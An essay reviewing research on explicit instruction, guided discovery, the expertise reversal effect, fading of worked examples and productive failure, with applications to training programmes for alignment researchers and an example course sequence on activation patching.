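Kuhn and Dean (2005) objected that Klahr and Nigam had not reported whether children kept using the strategy after the lesson. A learner may follow a method when an adult has just asked for it and drop it later. An experiment by Chen and Klahr (1999) had already provided some evidence against this worry. Children who had received direct instruction still designed experiments better than a control group seven months later.

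Dean and Kuhn (2007), in *Direct instruction vs. discovery*, followed three groups of 15 children of the same age. One group worked for 12 sessions over ten weeks on problems that required the strategy. A second group did the same after a session of direct instruction, and a third had only the direct instruction. Dean and Kuhn concluded that direct instruction was neither necessary nor sufficient for children to learn the strategy firmly and keep it.

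The "not sufficient" finding is unsurprising, since the third group had one session and the first had 12. The "not necessary" finding is more interesting, because the two groups that practised differed only in the opening lesson. But with 15 children per group, a study can reliably detect only a very large difference, of about d = 1. The result shows that some children can learn the strategy through long practice on well-chosen problems, but it does not rule out that the opening lesson helped.

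A larger body of research on the strategy also does not favour direct instruction. Schwichow and colleagues (2016) analysed 72 studies of teaching it. *Let's talk evidence* (de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average effect was g = 0.58 where teachers explicitly taught the rule and 0.65 where they did not, a difference well within the margin of error. This does not contradict Klahr and Nigam, because a lesson can omit the rule and still give children examples, questions and feedback.

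### What discovery is compared with

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate discovery with help from discovery without it. De Jong and colleagues summarise three relevant meta-analyses. Alfieri and colleagues (2011) compared both kinds of discovery with explicit instruction, which included lectures, demonstrations and structured problem solving. Furtak and colleagues (2012) compared inquiry-based science teaching, in which pupils investigate evidence to reach conclusions that are new to them, with textbook-based and other traditional teaching. Lazonder and Harmsen (2016) asked how much inquiry benefits from guidance.

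| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfieri and colleagues | 164 in total | Unassisted discovery and explicit instruction | Explicit instruction did better |
| Alfieri and colleagues | Same 164 | Assisted discovery and explicit instruction | Assisted discovery did better |
| Furtak and colleagues | 37 | Inquiry and traditional teaching | Inquiry did better, especially when teachers guided it |
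| Lazonder and Harmsen | 72 | Inquiry with and without added guidance | Guidance added about half a standard deviation |

Either side of the debate could cite Alfieri and colleagues selectively, using only the first row to conclude that teachers should explain everything or only the second to conclude that learners should investigate. Lazonder and Harmsen's result is also easy to misuse. They found that guidance improves inquiry, but their result cannot establish whether guided inquiry is better than a good explanation, because both sides of the comparison involved inquiry.

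Lazonder and Harmsen also found no significant difference between six types of guidance, ranging from loose to highly specific. If this carried over to research, a mentor who asks good questions might help about as much as one who gives detailed instructions. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the types are equally effective, and the best type may depend on the task.

Some of the success of assisted discovery may come from the explanations it includes. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can include direct instruction, so a lesson classed as inquiry in one study might closely resemble a lesson classed as explicit teaching in another.

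Work described as an open-ended project can come with or without a mentor, and on this evidence the difference matters. Someone working alone on a self-chosen question is closer to unassisted discovery, which did worse than explicit instruction. A fellow who meets a mentor every week is closer to assisted discovery, although a mentor often cannot steer towards a known answer as a teacher can.

### The dispute between de Jong and Sweller

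Zhang, Kirschner, Cobern and Sweller began the latest round of the debate in 2022 by arguing that science education policy promoted inquiry while ignoring controlled experiments that favoured explicit instruction. De Jong and twelve co-authors replied in 2023 that the balance of evidence favours guided inquiry for learning concepts, and that teachers should often combine it with direct instruction. In 2024, Sweller, Zhang and colleagues answered in *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper* that this conclusion rests on the wrong kinds of study.

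Sweller and colleagues respond to studies of whole programmes mainly by repeating the objection from 2007. In one such study, of more than 8,000 students, Linn and colleagues (2006) compared a cohort that followed the usual science curriculum with one that spent two to ten days on inquiry-based units. The inquiry cohort did better overall, and significantly better in four of the six courses. But it also used new interactive visualisations, and Sweller and colleagues argue that technology, extra teacher training or novelty could explain such gains.

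De Jong and colleagues reply that the usual curriculum has its own advantages because teachers and students are used to it. Sweller and colleagues answer that familiarity is just another uncontrolled difference. They are right that such a study cannot identify inquiry as the cause of the gain. The study is more useful to someone choosing between two complete courses, since that choice includes all the differences between them.

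Sweller and colleagues also discount the meta-analyses, because these can mix programme studies with controlled experiments. They prefer randomised experiments that change one factor at a time. But their complaint that de Jong and colleagues rely solely on programme studies is too strong. De Jong and colleagues cite a review by Minner and colleagues (2010) that included 42 controlled comparisons of teaching with more and less inquiry. More inquiry had a significant advantage in 55 percent of the comparisons, and less inquiry in only one. They also cite a meta-analysis of teaching with computer simulations, which found effects of similar size whether or not the studies had assigned students at random. Sweller and colleagues can still object that a randomised study may change several factors at once.

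De Jong and colleagues also set aside evidence. They discount a meta-analysis of 328 studies by Stockard and colleagues (2018), which favoured direct instruction, because it did not say what kind of teaching the comparison groups received. The meta-analysis also covered reading, mathematics, language and spelling, not science. They criticise Zhang and colleagues for citing a few experiments by a selected set of authors, and rely on reviews instead. As a result, they give little attention to the worked-example experiments, the strongest part of Sweller's case. But those experiments mostly compare studying a full solution with solving problems without help, so they do not show that a full solution is better than guided inquiry.

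The two sides also interpret results from PISA, the international school tests, differently. In the 2015 data, pupils who reported more inquiry in their science lessons tended to score lower, which Zhang and colleagues took as evidence against inquiry. De Jong and colleagues point out that, up to a certain amount, more inquiry was associated with higher scores. In another analysis, of more than 150,000 pupils, guided inquiry was associated with higher scores in all 16 regions that used it. These correlations don't establish whether inquiry raises or lowers scores, because pupils may misreport their lessons and schools may choose a method based on how their pupils are already doing.

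Two studies in de Jong and colleagues' review come closer to a fair contest, because researchers designed the lessons on both sides:

- Schuster and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned students on a summer course to eight days of direct instruction or inquiry about motion and light. They repeated this for five years, with more than 100 students a year, and found no significant difference.
- Lederman and Lederman (2009) trained teachers in the United States and Sweden to teach some classes by direct instruction, some by inquiry and some by a mixture. They found no differences in knowledge of the subject, knowledge of inquiry or attitudes to science.

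These results suggest that the choice of method matters less when both versions are well designed. They also fit poorly with both sides' views. Explicit instruction had no clear advantage in either study, and in the second, combining the two methods, roughly as de Jong and colleagues recommend, worked no better than either method alone.

The two groups disagree less about practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Sweller and colleagues still want novices to get full explanations first and open-ended problems later, but they do not mind if others call this sequence a mixture of explicit teaching and inquiry. De Jong and colleagues allow the explanation to come before, during or after an investigation. The remaining disagreement is mostly the one from 2007, about whether to hold back an explanation while a beginner tries a complex problem.

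De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2024) published a further reply, but newer research has moved towards questions of order and design. *Instructional sequences in science teaching* (Zhang and Sweller, 2024) tests whether the best order of investigation and explanation depends on the material's complexity. *Why not have the best of both worlds?* (De Jong, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025) explores how to use principles of direct instruction, such as demonstration and structured practice, inside inquiry lessons. Its co-author Schwichow had found no advantage for explicitly teaching the control-of-variables rule in an earlier analysis. *Science inquiry instruction and direct instruction* (Sturrock, Woods-McConney and Maor, 2025) looks at how teachers use both methods in ordinary lessons.

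### How far the results reach

Most of the learners in these experiments were schoolchildren. De Jong and colleagues cite a few studies of university students, with mixed results. Richter and colleagues (2022) found that direct instruction taught students more about photosynthesis than inquiry did, but only among those with a low opinion of their own ability in the subject. Kogan and Laursen (2014) found that low-achieving students who took an inquiry-based mathematics course got higher grades in later courses than similar students who had attended lectures. Other students did about equally well in later courses after either type of teaching. Applicants who get into MATS or ARENA have already done well in technical work, so they may resemble these other students more than Klahr and Nigam's nine-year-olds.

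The teaching was also short. Klahr and Nigam's lesson took part of one day, and Dean and Kuhn's teaching had only 12 sessions over ten weeks, whereas a MATS fellow works full-time for about ten weeks. Sweller and colleagues concede that controlled experiments tend to be shorter than studies of whole programmes and are difficult to run in ordinary classrooms. Such short experiments show little about whether learners keep going after weeks without results, which matters a great deal on a research project.

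Many of the tests came soon after the teaching, and later tests can give different results. De Jong and colleagues cite a classroom study by Vitale and colleagues (2016) in which direct instruction led to fewer errors during learning but worse performance on a later test. In Chen and Klahr's study, however, direct instruction did better on a test seven months later. Training programmes therefore have reason to test trainees again months later, and not to judge an exercise by how smoothly trainees get through it.

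Again, the hardest difference to allow for is that the teachers knew the answers. Klahr and Nigam's poster task came closest to open-ended work, because there was no single correct criticism to find. Two people scored the children's comments independently and agreed 83 percent of the time on which were valid. A programme could assess trainees similarly by asking them to criticise a flawed draft paper. That would measure how well they judge a finished study, but not how well they choose a question, which the children never had to do because Klahr and Nigam had them study ramps.

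## Experiments on the expertise reversal effect

Average effects like these can hide large differences between learners who know little about a task and those who already know a good deal. According to cognitive load theory, guidance should help less as learners' knowledge grows and eventually hinder their learning. The most direct test is to follow the same people from their first lesson until they are competent, as Kalyuga did with trade apprentices.

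### Apprentices and relay circuits

In 2001, Kalyuga and three colleagues, Chandler, Tuovinen and Sweller, reported on inexperienced apprentices in mechanical trades who were learning about relay circuits. A relay is a switch that an electric current opens or closes. In one experiment, the apprentices learned to write programs for such circuits. In another, they learned to write switching equations, which state when current will flow. If a lamp lights when switches A and B are both closed, or when C is closed, the equation is

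lamp = (A and B) or C.

Kalyuga describes the design that these and several related experiments shared:

1. One group studied worked examples while the other solved problems.
2. Everyone took a test and rated their mental effort.
3. Everyone had the same intensive training sessions, spread over up to several weeks.
4. The researchers compared the two methods again, using more complex tasks.

The table gives the effect sizes at the start and after training. A positive d favours worked examples. The third row comes from a related experiment, also from 2001, that compared worked examples with exploration, in which learners designed their own circuits on screen and then wrote equations for them.

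| Task | Compared with worked examples | Learners | d at the start | d after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for relay circuits | Solving problems | 24 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Switching equations | Solving problems | 24 | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| Switching equations | Exploration | 17 | 0.69 | −0.33 |

In the first experiment, worked examples helped a great deal at the start and made little difference later. In the second, the apprentices were already somewhat familiar with the task, so worked examples and problem solving did about equally well at first, and problem solving did better after training. We see the advantage shift from worked examples to problem solving only when we combine these two experiments, or in the third experiment, which had just 17 learners.

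These samples are small. If the 24 apprentices in the first experiment were split evenly between groups, the true effect behind the d of 0.90 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.7. But the change was in the same direction all three times, and since everyone had the same training between the tests, differences between types of people can't explain it.

### Reversals in other tasks

Kalyuga's 2007 review covered experiments with more than 2,200 participants, from primary school pupils to university students. Full reversals, with clear differences in both directions, were less common than partial ones, in which a method clearly helped one group but made no significant difference to the other.

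Clarke and colleagues (2005) studied a choice similar to one that alignment programmes face. They taught mathematics through spreadsheets, with some students learning to use the spreadsheet first and others learning both together. Students who knew little about spreadsheets learned much more mathematics when the spreadsheet lessons came first (d = 1.47), while those with more experience did somewhat better learning both at once (d = −0.30). The groups had only 8 and 12 students, so the numbers are rough, but the result suggests that someone who has never used PyTorch should learn it before starting on interpretability, and that a programmer who knows most of it can learn the rest while studying interpretability.

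A reversal can also happen within two weeks. Leahy and Sweller (2005) taught primary school children to read temperature graphs, either by studying worked instructions or by looking away and imagining the steps. With complex material, studying was better at first (d = 0.97). Two weeks later, when the same children knew more, imagining was better (d = −0.79).

Two other results limit the rule. Seufert (2003) gave students help in connecting a scientific text with its pictures, and those who knew least could not use the help because they lacked the basic concepts. Lee and colleagues (2006) added icons, such as burners for temperature, to a simulation of a gas. The icons hindered knowledgeable pupils when the lesson covered two quantities at a time, but helped everyone when it covered three. The amount of help a learner needs therefore depends on the difficulty of the task as well as what they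 know, and a trainee who has outgrown hints on simple exercises may need them again on harder ones.

Researchers disagree about why extra explanation can hinder knowledgeable learners. Kalyuga attributes it to the effort of reconciling the explanation with what they already know, and in several experiments knowledgeable learners did report less mental load when they got less explanation. McNamara and colleagues (1996) similarly found that knowledgeable readers got more from a science text with some of its connecting explanations removed, but thought this was because the readers had to work harder to fill the gaps. Motivation may also contribute, since people who know a subject may resent being led through it.

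If the harm comes from reading redundant text, folding a notebook's hints and solutions should prevent most of it. If it comes from too little effort, folded solutions could still do harm, because learners might open them too soon.

### The costs of too much help and too little

The largest summary of this research is a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covers 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, gives the main results. Learners with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while those with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = −0.428). The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools. Alignment trainees are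 mostly adults doing technical work, so they resemble the groups with the stronger effects.

The effect for beginners is slightly larger, which suggests that removing help too early costs more than removing it too late. But the difference is small. Suppose a teacher doesn't know whether a trainee is a beginner at some task, and puts the probability at p. Giving a lot of help is the better bet if

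p × 0.505 > (1 − p) × 0.428,

which is true when p is above 0.46. If the two effects were equal, the threshold would be 0.50. On these averages, a teacher should lean towards help only when it is close to a coin toss.

An experiment on how quickly to withdraw guidance also supports caution, though not consistently. In a doctoral dissertation, Reisslein (2005) taught electrical circuits to first-year engineering students using backward fading, in which the first example is complete, the next leaves the last step to the learner, the one after that leaves the last two, and so on. One group had a step removed with every example, a second had a step removed with every other example, and a third went straight to solving whole problems.

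| Comparison | d for students who knew little | d for students who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Slow fading and fast fading | 1.30 | −0.47 |
| Slow fading and no fading, with problems from the start | 0.51 | −0.42 |

A positive d means slow fading worked better. In the first row, beginners lost almost three times as much from fast fading as the others lost from slow fading. In the second row, the two losses are nearly equal. The beginners' results also imply, oddly, that fast fading was worse for them than no worked examples at all, but chance could easily produce that in groups of about 20.

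The results in Kalyuga's review are consistent with the first row. Across its 48 pairs of effect sizes, the median is about 0.77 for beginners and −0.46 for more knowledgeable learners. However, Kalyuga arranged the comparisons so that the beginners' effects would be positive, which exaggerates them, and some comparisons were between formats such as still and animated pictures.

Withholding guidance from beginners might do more harm than giving more advanced learners guidance they don't need. A learner can at least skim an unnecessary explanation, but a beginner who doesn't get a necessary one has nothing to replace it with. Also, the "experts" in these experiments often knew only a little more than the beginners, so some may still have benefited from parts of the help.

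Keeping help slightly too long is therefore probably safer than removing it too early, at least when learners can skip it. But this doesn't justify months of extra notebooks, because the experiments compared test scores after a few lessons and didn't account for the research a trainee could have done in the meantime.

### Prior knowledge and how much people learn

In *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who start with more knowledge learn more, using 8,776 effect sizes from 493 studies. They used correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

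Knowledge before teaching predicted knowledge afterwards well, with an average correlation of 0.53, but this is weak evidence of how much people learned. If a course taught nothing, nobody's score would change, and the correlation between the first and last scores would be perfect.

To measure learning, Simonsmeier and colleagues used the share of the possible improvement that each person achieved:

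normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before).

A learner who goes from 0 to 50 percent and one who goes from 80 to 90 percent both have a gain of 0.5, since each has closed half of the gap to 100 percent. The average correlation between prior knowledge and this gain was −0.06, which is not significantly different from zero.

Results vary widely around the average. Simonsmeier and colleagues expect 95 percent of them to fall between −0.69 and 0.62, so prior knowledge sometimes helps learning a great deal and sometimes does real harm. Part of the variation depended on how cognitively demanding the teaching was. People who knew more tended to gain more when the demands were higher, and people who knew less tended to catch up when they were lower. The expertise reversal effect predicts this pattern if demanding lessons give less guidance, although neither correlation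 was clearly different from zero by itself.

Simonsmeier and colleagues suggest two explanations for the many results near zero. One is that prior knowledge has good and bad effects that partly cancel out. For example, children who know whole numbers well can misapply that knowledge to fractions. The other is that learners need a certain amount of knowledge, beyond which more makes little difference. Someone has to be able to spell to write an essay, but a champion speller won't necessarily learn to write better essays. They could not test which explanation is right.

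If the threshold explanation holds for research skills, trainees need enough PyTorch to run an experiment without constant trouble, but further PyTorch exercises would do little to help them learn research. The explanation also matters for admissions, because an entrance test of current knowledge will tend to select people who are strong at the end of the programme, and they may not be the people who gain most from it.

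### Deciding when to withdraw help

An adaptive schedule withdraws help when there is evidence that the learner is ready, rather than at the same point for everyone, as a fixed schedule does. The evidence has to be quick to collect, since a long test after every exercise would take up much of the lesson.

Kalyuga and Sweller (2004) briefly showed learners a problem and asked only for their first step. Given 4(x − 1) = 20, for example, a beginner might write 4x − 4 = 20, while someone with more practice might write x − 1 = 5 or go straight to x = 6. Those who skip steps have probably learned the procedure well. Scores on these tests correlated with scores on ordinary tests at up to 0.92, and the quick tests took as little as a fifth of the time.

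This works less well when a problem has several good first steps, so Kalyuga also tried showing learners possible steps and asking whether each was correct. For motion problems and graph transformations, the results correlated at 0.71 and 0.75 with what researchers saw when they filmed the same students solving problems and thinking aloud. The tests took about a third of the time. This version could suit code, which people can write correctly in many ways, but someone still has to know which steps are correct.

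Kalyuga and Sweller then built the first-step test into an algebra tutorial. Learners in the adaptive group moved on to examples with more steps missing if they passed, and repeated the stage if they failed. Learners in the comparison group got either the same tasks as a paired learner in the adaptive group or the whole tutorial. The adaptive group gained more knowledge (d = 0.46). In a second experiment, the tutorial also took account of how hard learners found each task, and the difference was 0.55.

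A later tutorial on motion problems let learners move on if they correctly judged every step before the final answer and rated the task below 5 on a nine-point difficulty scale. Learners taught under this rule needed less teaching time and reported less mental load than those on a non-adaptive schedule. But a second adaptive rule did just as well, so the exact rule may not matter much.

The comparison groups in these experiments followed schedules that were not adapted to them, and some followed a schedule made for another learner. The results therefore show that adapting the schedule to the learner helps, but they do not show that software does this better than a teaching assistant who looks at the learner's screen.

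Learners could also choose for themselves what to study next. According to Kalyuga, earlier research on learner control was inconclusive and more often negative than positive, and people probably need to know a fair amount before they can choose well. In a pilot study by Corbalan and colleagues (2006), learners who picked a task from a suitable set chosen by software scored somewhat higher (d = 0.25) than those whose tasks the software chose alone.

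Whether learners should decide for themselves may depend on the kind of decision. In *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?* (2025), Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues pooled 217 studies of university students learning with simulations. They found that software made better decisions about how much support to give, while learners seemed to do better at deciding how to progress through the tasks. ARENA leaves this second kind of decision to learners when it advises them to complete only the exercises that seem worth the effort. Letting beginners decide whether they need an explanation would be riskier, since they may not realise what they have missed.

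### An illustration with activation patching

The following untested sequence illustrates how a course writer might gradually reduce help when teaching activation patching, a technique for finding which of a model's internal states affect its answer.

The technique needs two similar prompts with different answers. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should favour "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", it should favour "John". Let L be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The learner runs the second prompt but replaces the activations at one layer and one word with those from the first prompt, and then calculates how much of the original preference has returned:

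R = (L with the replacement − L on the second prompt) / (L on the first prompt − L on the second prompt).

If L is 3 on the first prompt, −3 on the second, and 1.5 with the replacement, then R = (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75, which means the replacement has restored three quarters of the difference.

The whole procedure has five steps:

- A. Choose two prompts that differ in one relevant respect.
- B. Run the first prompt and store the activations.
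- C. Run the second prompt with one stored activation in place of its own.
- D. Calculate R, and repeat for every layer and word.
- E. Decide what the pattern of results supports.

This sequence fades the three coding steps backwards and leaves the two steps that need the most judgement until later. It doesn't start with step E, the last step, as strict backward fading would, because that step is probably one of the hardest here. In algebra, the last step is often the easiest because everything before it is done.

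| Round | What the model has to get right | Steps the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who receives the drink | None; the learner studies the full example |
| 2 | The capital of France or Italy | D |
| 3 | A singular or plural verb | C and D |
| 4 | "He" or "she" | B, C and D |
| 5 | The opposite of "hot" or "big" | B, C, D and E |
| 6 | Something the learner chooses | All five |

Each round uses a new behaviour so that the learner can't just copy the previous code. Before each round, the notebook could show a half-finished analysis and give the learner 30 seconds to say what comes next. Learners who answer correctly and find the question easy move on, while the rest get another example with the same steps missing.

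In round 5, a learner might calculate everything correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A high R means that replacing the activation is enough to restore much of the answer, but the model may have other routes to that answer, and the activation may not have the same effect on other prompts. Course writers can explain these limits in round 1 and check in round 5 whether the learner applies them without a reminder.

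An experienced PyTorch programmer could probably skip to round 5 after one look at the full example. A psychologist who has designed many controlled experiments might choose good prompts straight away but need all the help with the code, so no single starting round is right for both.

### Being senior and being an expert

An "expert" in these experiments may lack what the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* calls high-level professional expertise. In one experiment in Kalyuga's review, the more expert learners were high-school students who scored in the top half of their group on a coordinate geometry pretest. The experiments therefore provide good evidence about when to drop hints from an exercise, but hardly any about how much guidance an established scientist needs on an open problem.

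A physicist with a doctorate who is starting on reinforcement learning can probably read the equations without help, and explaining what a gradient is would waste their time. But they may never have seen an agent's training fail, and may not know whether to suspect the reward, the code or too little exploration. They are a beginner at diagnosing such failures and should benefit from worked examples of failed training runs, each with a full account of how someone found the fault.

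Their experience could even mislead them. Someone used to fitting models to a fixed set of measurements may take a falling error as a sign of progress. In reinforcement learning, the agent's own behaviour determines what data it gets, so the error can fall while the agent gets worse at its task. A less experienced trainee might not have to unlearn that expectation.

A few next-step questions at the start of each topic would take minutes. The physicist could then skip the exercises on gradients and do the slowest version of those on reinforcement learning.

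## Experiments on attempting problems before being taught

Fading gives learners the full explanation first. Manu Kapur, who studies learning at ETH Zurich, has spent years testing the reverse order, called productive failure, in which learners attempt problems before getting the explanation. Both orders include a full explanation, unlike unassisted discovery.

### Inventing a measure of consistency

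In *Productive failure in learning the concept of variance*, Kapur (2012) reported an experiment with 133 pupils aged 14 and 15 at a public school in Singapore. None had studied standard deviation before. The same teacher taught every class for four 50-minute lessons. Some classes tried a problem before the teacher explained the concept, and the others had the explanation first.

Kapur and Roll, in *Productive Failure*, reproduce the problem. The managers of a football club want to hire the most consistent of three strikers. Pupils see how many goals each striker scored in each of 20 years and have to invent a formula for consistency. All three strikers average 14 goals, with a worst year of 9 and a best year of 19, so neither the average nor the range can separate them. The standard deviation can:

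SD = √(sum of (goals − 14)² over all years / 20).

It comes to 2.4 for Dave Backhand, 2.6 for Mike Arwen and 3.4 for Ivan Right, so Backhand is the most consistent.

The pupils who started with the problem worked on it for 40 minutes without guidance. Groups produced six solutions on average, but none found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked well. A typical attempt in these experiments was to add up the year-to-year changes. Ignoring the signs, this gives 54 for Backhand, 84 for Arwen and 91 for Right. The formula correctly picks Backhand as the most consistent striker, but it makes Arwen look almost as erratic as Right because Arwen's better and worse years alternate. If we sort each striker's years from worst to best, the total falls to 10 for all three. The total therefore depends on the order of the years, which has no effect on the spread of the scores.

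The teacher then compared the pupils' solutions and worked through the standard deviation, and the pupils solved three practice problems. In the other classes, the teacher began with worked examples, and pupils solved a similar problem after each one. They then did the striker problem and the same three practice problems.

On a test the next day, both groups did about equally well at calculating and interpreting standard deviations. The pupils who had tried the problem first did significantly better at explaining why the formula has the form it does and at correcting flawed alternatives. They also did better on transfer questions about normalisation, a related idea that nobody had taught them. Within this group, pupils who had generated more solutions scored higher on all three parts of the test, though this could be because stronger pupils had more ideas.

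### How much the attempt itself contributes

*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) reports a similar experiment that shows how large the differences can be. It compared two classes in a boys' school, 74 pupils in all. One class spent two of its four lessons on the striker problem before any teaching, so it solved fewer problems overall than the other class. It also had no homework.

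| Part of the test (scored out of 10) | Problem first | Teaching first |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a standard deviation | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Comparing sets of data | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Judging flawed measures of spread | 6.1 | 3.0 |

The last difference corresponds to a d of about 1.4, which is very large for a few lessons. The true effect may well be smaller. Each method was tested on only one class, so any other difference between the classes would count towards the effect. The questions about flawed measures also resembled the problem-first class's lessons, in which pupils had invented such measures and heard the teacher compare them.

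Kapur and Bielaczyc's next experiment addressed part of this second doubt. One class invented solutions as before, while another spent the same two lessons studying and ranking seven solutions from earlier pupils, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. The inventors still did better at judging flawed measures (4.8 against 3.4) and on a near-transfer question (7.5 against 5.1), but no better on the other two parts. In a third experiment, the comparison class's teacher explained ten features of the concept, such as why the formula squares the differences and why it divides by the number of values. This time the inventors kept a significant advantage only at judging flawed measures. An unusually thorough explanation can apparently give pupils much of the benefit of attempting the problem first, but few teachers know their pupils' likely mistakes well enough to give one.

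These experiments all compared whole classes, but *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014) describes two studies in which Kapur assigned students at random. Students again gained high procedural knowledge whether they tried problems before or after instruction, but those who tried problems first understood the concept better and were better at transferring it to new problems.

Kapur's work builds on research into preparation for future learning, meaning how well an experience equips people to learn from what comes next. In 2004, Schwartz and Martin also had ninth-grade pupils invent statistical measures. They put a worked example inside some copies of a later test, and pupils who had invented measures made better use of it than pupils who had learned a standard procedure. An ordinary test would not have shown this benefit, because it gives people nothing new to learn from. A programme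 that tests trainees only on what they can already do could miss it too.

### The pooled results

*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) combined 53 studies with more than 12,000 participants and 166 comparisons between trying problems before instruction and trying them after. Trying problems first led to better conceptual understanding and transfer (g = 0.36, 95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.51). Neither order had an advantage for procedural knowledge (g = −0.03).

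The effect was larger, from 0.37 to 0.58, when the lessons followed the principles of productive failure closely. Sinha and Kapur scored each study on seven features. The four most strongly linked to better results were:

- evidence that learners had produced several solutions
- group work during the attempt
- teaching that built on learners' own solutions
- discussion during the teaching, instead of a lecture

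Fewer than half of the comparisons included teaching that built on learners' solutions, so many were tests of the order alone.

Two kinds of comparison favoured teaching first, one of them with children in roughly their second to fifth years of school. The average for these children was −0.09, but the reported 95 percent interval, −0.92 to −0.16, doesn't contain it, so the figures are useful mainly for their direction. Young children may lack relevant knowledge or not know how to check their own attempts.

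The other exception, general skills such as the control-of-variables strategy, matters more for researchers. Sinha and Kapur cite Chase and Klahr (2017) to explain that a child who wants a ball to roll as far as possible may change everything at once, get a long roll and see no failure to learn from. In the striker problem, by contrast, pupils can see that two players have the same average. Trainees who design a badly controlled steering experiment also see no failure, because the code runs and the plot looks fine. Instructors who ask trainees to design a test before seeing the published ones should probably first tell them what a good test has to rule out.

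Sinha and Kapur also estimate that the true effect is 0.87 after allowing for publication bias. This estimate is hard to accept, because correcting for missing unfavourable results should not normally more than double an average. They use only the statistically significant results, so when effects vary, the estimate describes the successful studies better than the whole set. The uncorrected average of 0.36 is a better guide.

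Even that figure has weaknesses. Sinha and Kapur searched only among articles that cited at least one of five papers on productive failure, all written or co-written by Kapur, so they would have missed studies that compared the two orders for other reasons. The studies with strict random assignment also showed smaller effects than the classroom studies, though the difference was not significant. They had on average 32 percent of the recommended features, against 77 percent in the classroom studies. The studies that followed the productive failure design most closely were therefore mostly the ones least able to rule out other causes.

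### Help during the first attempt

*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a companion analysis, covers 118 comparisons from 33 articles. Learners who got hints or other support while attempting problems before a lesson learned about as much as those who got none (g = −0.08, slightly in favour of support, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.04). Unsupported problem solving came out 0.22 ahead of other ways of preparing for a lesson, such as studying a worked example. Neither difference was statistically significant.

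Support can still matter. Most of the support in these studies aimed to help learners succeed, but in experiments for the doctoral thesis *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), Sinha also deliberately nudged students towards poor solutions. These nudges may have led to better understanding than nudges towards good solutions, and both groups did better than students who had no support. A teaching assistant could similarly ask a pair to pursue a doubtful idea until it fails, which takes less time than waiting for them to stumble on its flaw.

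### Experiments in which teaching first did better

Cognitive load theory predicts that an early attempt will overload beginners if the problem has many parts that they must consider together. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, tested this with Australian children aged about ten. The children had to find the most efficient light bulb:

| Bulb | Energy used per second | Light energy given out per second | Efficiency |
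|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 joules | 15 joules | 50% |
| B | 20 joules | 12 joules | 60% |
| C | 30 joules | 12 joules | 40% |

The children saw only the bulbs and the two energy columns. Many would choose A because it gives out the most light, although B wastes a smaller share of its energy. Ashman and colleagues counted eight interacting elements in the solution, including the two energy values, the division and the comparison between bulbs. In a second experiment, they gave the heat energy instead of the light energy, so the children had to subtract first, which raised the count to twelve.

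Ashman and colleagues randomly assigned half the children to work on problems before a 25-minute lesson and the other half to work on them after it. All the children took the lesson together. Each group had 15 minutes for the problems, while the other group read an unrelated text. The researchers tested the children six days later in the first experiment and one day later in the second.

Children who had the lesson first did better on similar problems in both experiments (d = 0.56 and 0.57). On transfer problems, which included electric fans, their advantage was 0.47 in the first experiment, just short of statistical significance, and 0.56 in the second. These results are good evidence that teaching first can be better, but weaker evidence that complexity is the reason, because four extra elements barely changed the effect sizes and neither experiment included a simple problem.

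Zhang and Sweller's 2024 study of science lessons found that students who knew less about the topic learned more when the explanation came first, while those who knew more did better when they investigated first. This fits cognitive load theory, because people with more knowledge can treat several elements as one. *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* (Chen and Kalyuga, 2019) suggests that the number of interacting elements may explain why the two research traditions keep getting opposite results.

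The evidence on adults is mixed. Ashman and colleagues cite Weaver and colleagues (2018), who found that solving problems first improved undergraduates' conceptual knowledge of physics, and Cook (2017), who found that worked examples prepared biology undergraduates for a statistics lesson better than productive failure did. The newsletter article *productive failure* describes a programming experiment in which students who struggled before instruction learned the most overall. Programming is closer to a trainee's work than light bulbs are, but Sinha and Kapur say more research is needed to know whether the method helps postgraduates and professionals.

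### The argument over comparison groups

Ashman and colleagues object that many experiments favouring productive failure changed more than the order of teaching and problem-solving. In Schwartz and colleagues (2011), the two groups did different tasks apart from the lecture. In Jacobson and colleagues (2017), they had different teachers. Kapur's 2014 studies kept everything else the same, but only by asking students who already knew the standard method to spend a long time solving one problem in several ways. Ashman and colleagues doubt that any teacher would do this. If they are right, Kapur's studies compared productive failure with a weak version of teaching first.

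They prefer a simpler comparison, in which learners get the same worked example and the same problem in either order. In all the studies of this kind that they cite, seeing the example first was better. But an example that follows a problem does not refer to the learner's own attempt, and Kapur and Roll consider it essential to contrast that attempt with the correct solution.

Sinha and Kapur reply that strict experiments often leave out the features that make productive failure work, and that critics then treat the poor results as evidence against the whole method. The same objection can be made to Ashman and colleagues' experiments. Their ten-year-olds belonged to the age group for which Sinha and Kapur found no benefit, and the children worked from booklets for 15 minutes. The lesson corrected a common mistake but did not discuss the children's own solutions.

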